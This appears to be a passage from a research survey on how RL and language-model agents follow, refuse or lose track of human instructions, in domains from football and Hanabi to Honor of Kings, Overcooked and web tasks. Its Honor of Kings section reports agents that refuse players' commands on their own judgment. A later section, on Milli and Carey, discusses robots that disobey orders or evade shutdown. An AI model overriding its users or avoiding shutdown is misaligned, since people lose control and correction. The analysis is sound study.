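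Setting the budget to zero doesn't solve this. Costs can't be negative, so λ could only rise, and if some collisions are unavoidable, it would keep rising until the agents barely moved. The guarantee Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove for their own method also requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

Trained agents may also exceed the limit on average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian, a single-agent relative of SMALL's training method, and a cost budget of 25. In the hardest traffic, 39.2% of test episodes exceeded the budget, and 31.6% exceeded four times the budget. The episodes above four times the budget were enough to put the average cost above 31. Adding scores from a model that compares images with text reduced these shares to 26.0%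 and 19.4%. But 28.6% of episodes then had no cost and almost no reward, up from 5.2%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that did very little.

SMALL's ant robots kept most of their reward, so they weren't obeying by standing still. Their remaining cost of 5.8 counts violations and can't be converted into a compliance rate, because it could come from a few short breaches in nearly every episode or from long ones in a minority. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee and propose combining it with a shield, a separate program that blocks forbidden actions as agents attempt them. The shield would need its own reliable way to recognise violations. If it relied on the same small language model, it would let through the same violations that now go unpunished.

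## Instructions that set a style of play in football and Hanabi

A team can follow an instruction like "play defensively" to any degree, so a program can't count violations of it the way it can count how often a car overtakes on the wrong side. The team may defend a little more and win as often as before, or defend so much that it never scores.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, trained a team for such instructions without judging whether it obeys them. Their system, LCDSP (Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies), trains simulated footballers to respond to ten numbers called style parameters, and a small language model turns each instruction into values for these parameters. The balance between task and instruction is an input in LCDSP, so a sentence can change it, whereas in ICCO the designer fixes it before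 training.

### Ten adjustable rewards

The matches take place in Google Research Football, a simulator with offside, corners and red cards. Each match lasts 3,000 steps, and each side has five players. The learned policy controls four of them, and a built-in program controls the goalkeeper.

Six of the parameters run from 0 to 1 and set how much reward the team gets for winning, scoring, not conceding, holding the ball, having possession and passing. Two more, also from 0 to 1, set targets for how far apart the players stand and how far up the pitch they play. The last two are sets of switches for types of shot and movement, such as running or dribbling. All the players share each reward, so a player whose pass leads to a goal gets the same reward as the scorer.

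Before each training match, a program draws a complete set of values, written ω (omega), and keeps it until the end. The policy π and the value estimate V both receive ω as an input:

action: a drawn from π(a | s, ω)  
target for the value estimate: r_ω + γ V(s′, ω)

Here r_ω is the reward under that style. LCDSP never changes the style during a match, so ω is the same before and after each step, and the value of one style never enters the target for another. MAVIC needs a correction to achieve this when instructions change midway. All the styles in LCDSP still share the same network weights.

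### Which styles to practise

Even with only three settings for each of the eight continuous parameters, there are 6,561 combinations. Sun and colleagues therefore use prioritised style sampling, which draws some values more often than others. For each value of a parameter, the program measures how decisive the policy is, averaged over the other parameters. The measure is the entropy H of its choices, which is low when the policy strongly prefers one action. The chance of drawing a value is then proportional to

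e^(H_max − H)

where H_max is the highest entropy for any value of that parameter. Suppose the policy has an entropy of 2.0 when the reward for scoring is 0, 1.5 when it is 0.5 and 1.0 when it is 1. The program then draws these values 19%, 31% and 51% of the time.

Sun and colleagues take low entropy as a sign that the policy has learned a distinct way to play, and reason that a value at which entropy stays high may never produce a workable style. They also note that a team playing for possession has many sensible actions to choose from, so its entropy can stay high however well it plays. The method tended to favour high values for scoring, not conceding and playing far forward, which strongly affect results. Teams with low values for scoring or not conceding therefore had less practice, and may play worse than their style requires.

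Even so, the method worked much better than drawing all values equally often. Its average return across styles was 3.50, compared with 1.81. In matches where both sides drew random styles, its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 1,142, compared with 1,029. With that gap, the stronger team would be expected to take about 66% of the points, counting a draw as half a win.

### From a sentence to ten numbers

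The translator uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that stays unchanged during training. A further network turns the model's encoding of the instruction into a first guess for each parameter. The language model also encodes a fixed description of the behaviour that each parameter controls, and from this the network works out how to adjust the guess:

parameter value = scale × first guess + shift

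The training data came mostly from larger language models. GPT-4 wrote about 8,600 instructions for six tactics, DeepSeek-R1 assigned parameter values to each, and GPT-4 checked the values. Human experts then reviewed a tenth of the instructions, plus any whose values GPT-4 had rejected. The values treated as correct for the translator therefore mainly reflect another model's interpretation of each tactic.

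On instructions held back from training, the translator had a mean absolute error of 0.671 and took 0.094 seconds per instruction. A version with a language model six times as large reduced the error to 0.629 but took 0.785 seconds. The scale of these errors is unclear. The parameters lie between 0 and 1, so a translator that always output 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5, and 0.671 therefore can't be the average error per parameter. If it is the total over ten parameters, each is off by about 0.07 on average.

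The held-back instructions also described the same six tactics, so a translator could do well on them just by recognising the tactic. Its results on them don't show how it would handle a different kind of request. Some requests, such as "leave their striker unmarked", have no equivalent in the ten parameters.

### What the tactics changed

In the main test, Sun and colleagues played ten matches with each of 30 instructions per tactic, or 300 matches per tactic. The opponents used random styles. The team had an instruction throughout every match, so the results don't measure how it plays without one.

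| Tactic | Example of what the instructions ask | Effect on the matches |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attack | Apply steady pressure with calculated advances | More goals and shots than balanced play |
| All-out attack | Push the whole team forward and accept gaps in defence | More goals and shots than balanced play, but more goals conceded, fewer draws and a lower win rate |
| Balanced play | Combine defensive duties with attacking opportunities | The standard of comparison |
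| Counter attack | Defend deep, then break forward quickly | A deeper formation with more space between defenders and forwards, and more draws |
| Park the bus | Take no risks and protect the clean sheet | Players closer together and a very high draw rate |
| Tiki-taka | Win the ball back quickly and keep it with short passes | The most possession and the most passes |

These effects are what a football fan would expect. But they are averages over many instructions, and there is no rule for judging whether a team has "parked the bus", so there is no figure for instruction compliance.

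Sun and colleagues also replaced their translator with three general-purpose language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B. They report that their own translator matched the requested styles more closely, but that teams using it won less often than teams using most of the alternatives. They show the win rates for each tactic only in a chart.

All four translators controlled the same trained players, so apart from chance, the difference in win rate must come from the parameter values they set, not from damage to the policy. The closer translation produced styles that win less often, and that loss is unavoidable if the players follow the instructions. Some further loss may be avoidable, because a single policy that has to play every style may play each one less well than a specialist would. Measuring that loss would require training a separate team for each tactic.

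### Winning as one preference among ten

The reward for winning is one of the ten parameters, so an instruction can lower the team's incentive to succeed at its base task. DeepSeek-R1 did this for "park the bus", assigning very low values to both winning and scoring. The person may not have wanted that, since managers often order a team to defend because it is ahead and they want to win, and "preserve our clean sheet" doesn't mean that the result no longer matters. An advantage of LCDSP is that a designer can see the mistake in the parameter values and correct it, for instance by keeping the reward for winning at 1 whatever the instruction.

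This safeguard would achieve little on its own, though. Sun and colleagues set one parameter at a time to 0 or 1, kept the other continuous parameters at 0.5, and played 1,000 matches per setting against opponents with random styles.

| Parameter | Win rate at 0 | Win rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 53% | 57% |
| Scoring | 34% | 59% |
| Not conceding | 22% | 54% |
| Holding the ball | 48% | 47% |
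| Having possession | 46% | 49% |
| Passing | 50% | 47% |
| Spacing (0 = close together) | 50% | 33% |
| Formation (0 = deep, 1 = far forward) | 28% | 31% |

Removing the reward for winning lowered the win rate by only four percentage points, about the largest gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. The team was still rewarded for scoring and for not conceding, and a team that pursues both will usually win. Its average goal difference was better without the reward for winning (1.47 instead of 0.87), perhaps because that reward gives a team no reason to extend a lead.

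Other parameters affected results far more. When conceding carried almost no penalty, the team let in 10.9 goals per match and won 22% of the time. Extreme formations were nearly as bad, since a deep team rarely scored and an advanced one conceded 8.5 goals. A preference for passing or holding the ball made little difference. How much a style instruction harms results therefore depends mostly on how it changes attack, defence and positioning.

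The parameters also affect one another. Keeping the players close together produced 163 passes per match, more than the 150 from raising the reward for passing, because short passes are easier. A translator that responds to "pass more" by raising only the passing reward may therefore produce fewer passes than one that also brings the players closer together.

When Sun and colleagues raised four of the parameters between the extremes in steps of 0.05, the corresponding measures of play changed almost linearly. LCDSP can therefore distinguish "defend a little more" from "defend at all costs", a difference of degree that ICCO's waypoints can't express.

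### Choosing a convention in Hanabi

The earlier method instructRL uses an instruction only to choose between equally good conventions. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) tests it on Hanabi, a card game in which two players try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, earning a point per card, up to 25. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to tell the other player which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. Three misplayed cards end the game with a score of 0.

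Experienced Hanabi players give hints a second meaning. They may agree that a colour hint means "play these cards" and a rank hint means "keep these cards", or the other way round. A reward based only on the score does not favour the convention that a learner's human partner expects.

In instructRL, the person writes the convention down before training. A language model then reads the instruction and the partner's last move, and answers yes or no to questions such as "Should I play my card at position A?". The answers form a prior p, a rough guess at the right action, which gives more weight to each action that got a yes. The version based on Q-learning, called instructQ, uses the prior to choose actions:

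action: the a with the highest Q(τ, a) + λ log p(a)  
target: r + γ Q(τ′, a′), where a′ is chosen in the same way from the next history τ′

A second version, instructPPO, uses an actor-critic method and maximises

E[R] − λ KL(π ‖ p)

where R is the return and KL measures how far the policy π departs from the prior. (Hu and Sadigh's stated objective has a plus sign, but their loss function treats the term as a penalty, as here.)

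The weight λ sets how much the instruction counts relative to the expected score. In the Hanabi version of instructQ, a yes adds 1 to log p compared with a no, so λ = 0.15 gives the favoured action a 0.15-point advantage. Suppose a colour hint is worth 20.00 points, a rank hint is worth 20.05 and the instruction favours colour. The agent then gives the colour hint (20.15 against 20.05). If the rank hint were worth 20.30, the agent would give that hint despite the instruction.

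Hu and Sadigh halve λ at regular intervals, so by the end of training it is worth only about 0.01 points. By then the agent no longer needs λ to favour colour hints, because its partner has learned to read them as "play these cards" and giving them now leads to a higher score.

A smaller game shows how the reward can override the instruction. Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point and which lose one, and she tells Bob a number. Bob, who can pick up a ball or end the game, was instructed to select the same number as his partner. In all ten training runs, he learned to do so except when Alice repeated a number. In that case, he ended the game. Picking up the same ball again loses a point, so Alice repeats a number only when no good balls are left. Ending the game is therefore sensible, and Bob learned to do it from the reward, because the language model behind the prior could not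 determine when to stop.

### The cost in points

The Hanabi agents trained with an instruction scored almost as well as those trained without one. The table gives averages over three training runs, with each agent playing alongside a copy of itself.

| Training method | No instruction | Colour convention | Rank convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 23.96 | 23.78 | 23.92 |
| PPO (actor-critic) | 24.25 | 24.25 | 24.10 |

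The largest loss is 0.18 points, less than 1%. This supports the view that an instruction lowers the score only slightly when it just determines which of several equally good conventions the agents use. But neither instruction required the agents to play badly, and with such a small λ they would probably have ignored one that did, because InstructRL agents follow the instruction only when their options would score about the same.

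Over 1,000 games, Hu and Sadigh's agents strongly favoured the type of hint their instruction named, and relied on it more when choosing which card to play, but the paper doesn't report a compliance rate. With a simpler wording of the instructions, GPT-3.5 answered about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents lost only about 0.05 points when paired with agents trained on the original wording.

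Ten people then played one game with each of three agents: one trained without an instruction, one trained with an instruction they hadn't seen, and one whose instruction they had read.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost through errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Instruction not shown to the person | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| Instruction shown to the person | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

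The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Showing people the instruction raised the score by 10.9 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, even with only ten players. The agents in the last two rows came from the same training, so the improvement came from people knowing the instruction. Training with an instruction gave no visible benefit when the partner was unaware of it. It was useful because it produced an agent whose behaviour can be described in one sentence, which a person can read and rely on.

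### Does a new instruction need new training?

InstructRL keeps the instruction fixed during training, and each instruction produces a separate agent. A person who wants to switch from colour to rank hints in Hanabi has to train a new agent or load one trained in advance.

Hu and Sadigh tried to avoid this by adding the prior to an agent that had already trained without an instruction. When they paired this agent with one trained on the rank convention, the average score rose only from 21.13 to 21.30, whereas two agents trained on that convention score 23.78 together. The result for colour was similar. With a larger λ, the agent also played worse with a copy of itself. A convention depends on both how a player gives hints and how the partner interprets them, so changing the choice of action without further learning does not establish a new one.

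LCDSP needs no retraining as long as the ten parameters can express the request, because its policy was already trained on many styles. Agents that imitate people can also learn a range of styles. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, had a language model describe the distinctive behaviour in recordings of people at work. They then trained an agent, MIMIC, to act on such descriptions. As it acts, MIMIC periodically generates a new description, which Trivedi and colleagues call inner speech. A person can steer it by supplying the first description.

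MIMIC scored higher than an ordinary imitator in three Overcooked kitchens when each played with a model of a human partner. The scores were 151.8 against 115.8 in the most cramped kitchen, 121 against 113 in a ring-shaped one, and 227.6 against 215.8 in the third. But MIMIC generated its own descriptions in these games, so the results don't show how much obeying a person's description would lower the team's score.

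Trivedi and colleagues measured steering only on a task in which a single robot pushes one box into line with another. When one description steered the robot for the whole attempt, it succeeded 61% of the time with descriptions from the training data and 67% with new ones. Without steering, two versions of MIMIC succeeded 80% and 72% of the time. This suggests that steering lowers the success rate, but the comparison is rough because they had chosen the unsteered versions' settings for their good results. GPT-4o rated the match between the descriptions and the robot's movements at about 4 out of 5, but that score is hard to interpret without ratings for deliberately mismatched descriptions.

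MIMIC can also stop following an instruction that no one has withdrawn, because its own inner speech replaces the person's description at the first update. In one run, the robot began with the quick repositioning that the person had described, but did not keep it up after that update.

### Changing the style during play

None of these three systems was tested with a person changing the instruction during play. This omission is serious for football because managers often change tactics in response to the score.

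LCDSP could easily accept a change of style during a match. Translating an instruction into style parameters takes less than a tenth of a second, and the policy receives those parameters at every step. It also observes the score and the time remaining. But training may not have prepared it for the change, because a team with an attacking style attacked from kick-off and so rarely started from the deep positions that a defensive style would leave it in.

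The value estimate also assumes that the current style will last until the final whistle. This is correct for the last instruction of a match, such as "park the bus" with ten minutes left. Under earlier instructions, the team has no reason to prepare for a likely change of style. Agents trained with MAVIC have the same weakness. A direct test would switch the team's style at half-time and compare it with a team that had played the new style from the start, with both starting the second half from the same score and positions.

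## Honor of Kings: agents that choose which human commands to follow

In Honor of Kings, a mobile game from the Chinese company Tencent, two teams of five compete for resources on a map, and a team wins by destroying the crystal in the enemy's base. Players signal their plans to teammates throughout a match, so instructions keep changing. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained agents that receive these signals from human teammates and decide which ones to follow, as described in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*. Tencent's earlier agent, WuKong, could easily beat players in the top 1% but could not take orders from them.

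### From a signal on the map to a command

The Meta-Command Communication (MCC) system expresses every plan as a meta-command. Each meta-command consists of a location (one of 144 squares on the map), an event (which of the game's 103 units to deal with there, such as the dragon) and a time limit of 20 seconds. Expert players complete about 80% of these plans within that time.

Players give these commands by dragging a signal button to a point on a small map, rather than by typing or speaking. A hand-written program then extracts the location and the event. This avoids nearly all the difficulty of understanding language, but it limits what a person can ask for. Players can't use a signal to say "stay away from the dragon" or "hold the tower until I get back", or to give a reason.

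The agents' own plans take the same form as human commands. Gao and colleagues trained a network on recordings of top players to predict, from the current situation, where a player will be 20 seconds later and what they will be doing. Each agent uses this prediction as its own command, so it always has at least one alternative to a person's signal. The agents also send commands to the human players as signals on their maps.

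When an agent accepts a person's command, it goes to the location but ignores the event. It treats "Come and kill the dragon" as "come to the dragon", then does whatever its policy rates highest. Gao and colleagues considered it impractical to design a separate reward for every event.

The policy receives the chosen location along with its observations. Its reward during training was

game rewards + α × (distance to the location before the step − distance after it)

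As Gao and colleagues raised α, the agents completed more of the commands, and their win rate rose at first and then fell rapidly. With a large enough α, the agents completed nearly 100% of the commands but won far fewer matches, partly because they walked into places where they died. Gao and colleagues chose α = 16, which gave a completion rate of 82%.

At that setting, learning to carry out commands did not noticeably hurt performance on the base task. Agents that followed only their own commands won 49.2% of 600 matches against WuKong, about the rate expected between equally strong teams.

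### Choosing among commands

A further network, the selector, estimates the value of every command an agent has received, including its own, and the agent carries out the one with the highest value. The value of the next 20 seconds is

rewards before arrival + 2 × rewards after arrival

plus the discounted value of later periods. The rewards come from the game: 1 point for killing an enemy hero, −1 for dying, 2.5 for destroying the enemy's base, and smaller amounts for things like gold. The selector therefore doesn't estimate the chance of winning directly, but a mixture of things that usually help a team win.

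Suppose, using invented figures, that a player calls everyone to the dragon. An agent nearby expects to lose 0.2 points on the way and gain 1.5 in the fight, so the command is worth −0.2 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.8. Its own plan, to clear the top lane, is worth only 1.9, so it goes to the dragon. An agent across the map would arrive with two seconds left and gain only 0.1 points there. The command is then worth −0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0, so this agent refuses. The player may still be happy, since killing the dragon doesn't take the whole team.

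An agent keeps its chosen command until the next selection, 20 seconds later. In the published design, a new order therefore doesn't interrupt a command in progress, and the agent could respond too late to an urgent "retreat".

The selector learned only in matches among agents, each of which sent its teammates its own command about 80% of the time. Those commands imitated expert players, so the selector may misjudge an unusual command.

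### Matches with human players

Gao and colleagues recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. They played alongside three kinds of agent without being told which was which:

- agents that ignored people and followed only their own commands
- agents that picked a command at random
- MCC agents, which used the selector.

The opponents were always five agents of the kind that ignored people. The table gives the share of matches won.

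| Agents | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored people | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Picked at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| MCC | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Each player had 20 matches as the only human on the team. If these were split evenly among the three kinds of agent, each figure in the first two columns comes from about 100 matches. MCC's 12-point lead over agents that ignored a top player would then be only 1.7 times its standard error, but MCC led in all four columns. It also won 57.8% of its matches against WuKong in tests without people.

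The MCC agents responded to 73% of the commands from top players and 61% of those from the other players. Top players responded to 75% of one another's commands, so the agents responded to them about as often as a human teammate would. These rates measure how often the agents accepted a command, not how often they carried it out. The agents completed 82% of their own commands. If they complete the same share of the human commands they accept, they reach the right place for about 60% of top players' commands and 50% of the others'. They would have gone to some of those places anyway, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often agents that ignored people happened to do what a player had asked.

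Players rated the agents from 1 to 5 after each match. Top players gave MCC 4.1 for responding reasonably to their commands, compared with 2.5 for agents that picked commands at random and 2.2 for agents that ignored them. Overall, they rated MCC 4.5, the random agents 1.2 and the agents that ignored commands 2.5, so they evidently preferred having their commands ignored to having them followed at random.

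The higher win rate comes both from choosing well among human commands and from the good commands that MCC agents sent, 73–79% of which players followed. The agents that ignored people sent no commands. Separating the two effects would require a team of agents that followed human commands selectively but sent none of their own.

The comparison also lacks a team that obeyed every human command. An agent that picks commands at random is a poor substitute, since it sometimes rejects a good command and accepts a bad one. The experiment shows that choosing commands carefully works better than choosing them at random, but not how many matches a fully obedient team would lose.

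### The case for refusing

A bad command can waste the time of four agents or get them killed. Picking commands at random hurt results more with weaker players (a drop from 23% to 5%) than with top players (from 42% to 28%), as one would expect if weaker players give worse orders. Some refusals also help the person who gave the order, who usually wants to win and may not have noticed that the agents were too far away.

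Agents in this game, however, receive the same information about the match as their human teammates, unlike the guide dog that can see a car its handler can't. The argument for refusing commands therefore depends on the agents judging that information better, which is plausible for agents that can beat the best players.

Tencent has since applied the same principle to a shooter. In August 2026, a company researcher described agents that treat a player's words as one input among many, according to Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*. An agent ordered to find a vehicle while fighting an enemy at close range refuses and keeps fighting. For Honor of Kings, Tencent Cloud advertises a mode in which players command AI teammates by voice, but it gives no figures for how often the teammates obey.

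### Players who want something other than to win

The selector can't account for a player who doesn't put winning first. Someone might want to practise defending a tower, protect a friend's hero or try a reckless attack for fun. If complying would earn little reward in the game, the agents refuse. Repeating the signal doesn't help, because the selector treats it as another proposal with the same low value.

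The 2023 experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem because Gao and colleagues told the players to win as often as possible and paid them $5 a match plus $2 for each win.

Their later work suggests the problem is real. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues asked 30 Honor of Kings players to vote for their main goals. A high "most valuable player" score, which rates individual performance, got more votes than winning the match.

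They then trained agents to help a human teammate achieve such personal goals. Adding the person's success to the agents' reward worked badly because the agents earned reward even when they had contributed nothing. They learned to follow the person for the whole match. The improved version first estimates how well the person would do with ordinary teammates, then encourages only actions that lead to a better result.

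With these agents, top players' average score rose from 8.9 to 10.3, while their win rate fell from 52% to 46.7%. Other players' average score rose from 7.4 to 9.1, and their win rate fell from 34% to 30%. Each win rate comes from at most 300 matches, so the drops could be due to chance, though the win rate also fell slightly in tests with 10,000 simulated matches. Most players preferred the new agents. The study shows that an agent can serve people better while winning less, but because these agents took no commands, it doesn't show how players would react to a refusal.

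### A robot that learns from orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the general question with a mathematical model. A person knows what they want and orders a robot to take an action. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, but it can learn from the orders, and it may disobey. The person sometimes makes mistakes, giving each possible order a with a probability proportional to

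e^(value of a / b)

where b measures how erratic the person is. Suppose one action is worth 4 points to the person, another is worth nothing, and b = 2. The person then orders the better action 88% of the time. A robot that always obeys earns 3.52 points on average. A robot that has learned what the person wants can take the better action every time and earn 4, but it obeys only 88% of orders.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the first robot also always obeys, which is the best policy only when the person never makes mistakes. As the first robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

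This justifies disobedience better than MCC does. In the model, each order changes the robot's estimate of what the person wants, so someone who keeps asking for the tower can eventually raise the robot's estimate of how much it matters to them. MCC's selector learns nothing about the person from their commands.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The proof assumes that the robot can represent whatever the person cares about. Milli and colleagues give an example in which it can't. The robot considers two features of each action, and three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. Whatever weights the person gives these features, the middle action is never the single best choice. A robot limited to these features will therefore never follow an order to take it, however often the person repeats the order. But the middle action may be the best one if the person also cares about a third feature.

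In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with unneeded features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether any preferences it can represent would justify each one. If too many orders fail this check, the robot's model probably lacks something, and the robot obeys from then on. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did no harm to the others. An MCC agent could use a similar test, since a player who keeps sending commands that the selector rates as poor may want something that the selector doesn't measure.

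Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such safeguards fail if other parts of the robot are faulty. In one example, the robot can choose a safe route worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky route is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot always takes the risky route, since both values are above 1. It loses 50 points in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever the person orders.

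A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot has no reason to stop. If the designer builds in a shutdown that the robot can't refuse, the person can order the safe route and switch the robot off if it goes the other way. This earns 1 point in 90% of games and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

A robot may find a path on which a person can't send it the shutdown command. Carey found that making the robot indifferent to shutdown prevented this only when the detour left the robot worse off. If the detour brought even a tiny gain, the faulty robot took it.

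The ten-order test can also miss a wrong model. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later forum post, shows that robots of this kind can stop deferring even without a programming error, for instance if the person is not fully rational or if giving feedback is a burden.

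Carey disagrees with Milli and colleagues less than this suggests. Milli and colleagues want robots to judge orders for themselves eventually, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. Carey wants a small, separately checked module that can always override the robot, even if its other parts work badly, and that the robot has some reason to preserve.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds a similar priority into the agent's objective by ranking deference to people above any amount of task reward. For MCC, an override could be a special signal that bypasses the selector and goes straight to the policy, which already accepts commands. A player could then insist on where the agent goes, but the agent would still decide what to do there. Making every signal binding would probably go too far, since top players disregard a quarter of one another's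 commands.

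## Language-model agents given new instructions during a task

The agents in Honor of Kings weigh a command against rewards they learned to predict in training. A pretrained language model could instead read the instruction and direct the behaviour. It can already process a wide range of requests, and a designer can describe the base task in a prompt instead of training a policy for it. In ICCO, a prompt that explained the task did not replace the trained coordinator, but ICCO's language model planned only once, at the start. The agents in this section call a language model throughout the task.

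### A language model in the kitchen

The Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA) is an early example, which used 2023 models to play Overcooked alongside a person. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, divided the work among three parts:

- The Slow Mind, GPT-3.5, works out what the person means. If someone says "chop 3 tomatoes" and later "one more", it infers that they want another chopped tomato. It also checks whether the agent has finished the command.
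- The Fast Mind, a smaller model (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters), picks one of 21 macro-actions, such as "Chop Lettuce". It uses the person's own words until the Slow Mind's interpretation is ready.
- The Executor, a hand-written program, plans the path and makes each move.

HLA's low-level behaviour is therefore not a learned policy, and an instruction has no learned long-term objective to override there. The base task comes in one level higher, when the Fast Mind chooses:

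macro-action: the a with the highest log P(a | s) + α V(a | s)

P is the probability the language model gives to macro-action a in situation s, and V is a value the programmers set by hand for the macro-action's contribution to the score. The weight α is small while a command is unfinished and larger once the Slow Mind judges it complete. Suppose the person asks for lettuce. In this example, with invented figures, the model gives "Chop Lettuce" a probability of 0.6 and "Serve Soup" 0.2, but serving is worth 2 points more. The probabilities favor chopping by log 3, or about 1.1. The value term favors serving by 0.4 when α = 0.2, so the agent chops, and by 2 when α = 1, so it serves. Hu and Sadigh's instructRL adds the same two quantities, but it learns the task values and fixes the weight by the end of training.

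Changing α during play works only if the agent can tell when a command is over. In one test, a version without the Slow Mind kept making the soup the person had asked for, even after the order had disappeared from the list.

Sixty volunteers, 15 on each of four maps, then played a scored game with HLA and with two reduced versions of it. The table also gives results from separate tests of delay and of 30 complicated commands. A command counted as completed if the agent carried it out within 60 seconds in at least three of five attempts.

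| | Slow Mind only | Fast Mind only | Full HLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the Ring map | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Score on Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Score on Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Score on Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |
| Delay from command to macro-action | 4.16 s | 2.30 s | 1.07 s |
| Delay for a single move | 0.61 s | 0.28 s | 0.08 s |
| Complicated commands completed | 17 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

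Overcooked players make about three moves a second, so the version with only the Slow Mind lost about 12 moves before it reacted to a command, while full HLA lost about three. Players also preferred HLA overall. For each alternative, the share of players who ranked HLA above it exceeded the share who ranked HLA below it by more than 30 percentage points. This margin reached 50 points against the Slow Mind alone in the scored games.

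HLA completed 26 of 30 commands, which is the closest figure here to a rate of instruction compliance. But Liu and colleagues' example commands, such as "Chop 3 Lettuce", are for ordinary kitchen work, and none is a prohibition. The study doesn't show whether HLA would obey a ban that made the dish impossible, or how many points it lost by obeying commands.

Using a language-model agent instead of a learned policy can reduce base-task return even when no one gives it instructions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) compared planners built on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with two kinds of trained agent in several Overcooked kitchens, without human instructions. In seven of nine settings, at least one of the trained agents had a higher average score than every language-model agent. The largest gap was 1,237 points to 506,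 in a ring-shaped kitchen. In an open kitchen, however, the best language-model agent outscored the trained agents when playing with two of the three groups of partners.

### Web agents whose user changes the request

On a website, an agent's earlier actions can get in the way of a new instruction, because a form it filled in under the old request stays filled in. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied this with single agents, not teams. They took 165 tasks on websites that included a shop, a map and a discussion forum, and had a language model rewrite each user's opening request in three ways:

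- For an *addition*, the request leaves out a necessary detail, which the user supplies later.
- For a *revision*, it contains a mistake, which the user corrects.
- For a *retraction*, it contains an extra condition, which the user withdraws.

The first request and the later message together always make up the original task. Zou and colleagues first ran each agent without interruption and counted its actions, then replayed the run and sent the message 60% of the way through.

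Success was measured as the share of tasks that agents completed within k actions of the message. It rose quickly until k was about 10 and then levelled off. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30, so most agents that failed to adapt early still had not adapted by the 30th action.

The table shows the final percentage of tasks completed, calculated from the published counts. Figures in brackets are from comparison runs, in which the agent never received the message but still had to satisfy the final request.

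| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

In the comparison runs, where agents were not told of the change, they almost never satisfied the user when the first request contained a mistake. They did so much more often when it contained an extra condition, presumably because an answer that meets an unnecessary condition can still be right. The message therefore raised Opus's success rate by more than 50 percentage points for revisions, which correct a mistake, but by only about 20 for retractions, which remove a condition.

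However, these runs don't show how many failures the interruption caused. Opus failed 45% of the tasks with an addition, but it might have failed many of them even if it had known everything at the start, which Zou and colleagues did not test.

One of their examples shows that an agent can acknowledge a change without carrying it out. The user asked for the difference between walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported the difference for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the routes.

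Zou and colleagues also tested up to three interruptions per task, mixing the three kinds. Opus completed 5% of tasks with none, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied information that the agent needed for the right answer, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions themselves help. Opus did worse after three mixed changes than after any single change in the table, although the underlying tasks were the same. DeepSeek's success rate went from 21.2% to 20.6% when the third message was added.

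### Newer models and the missing comparison

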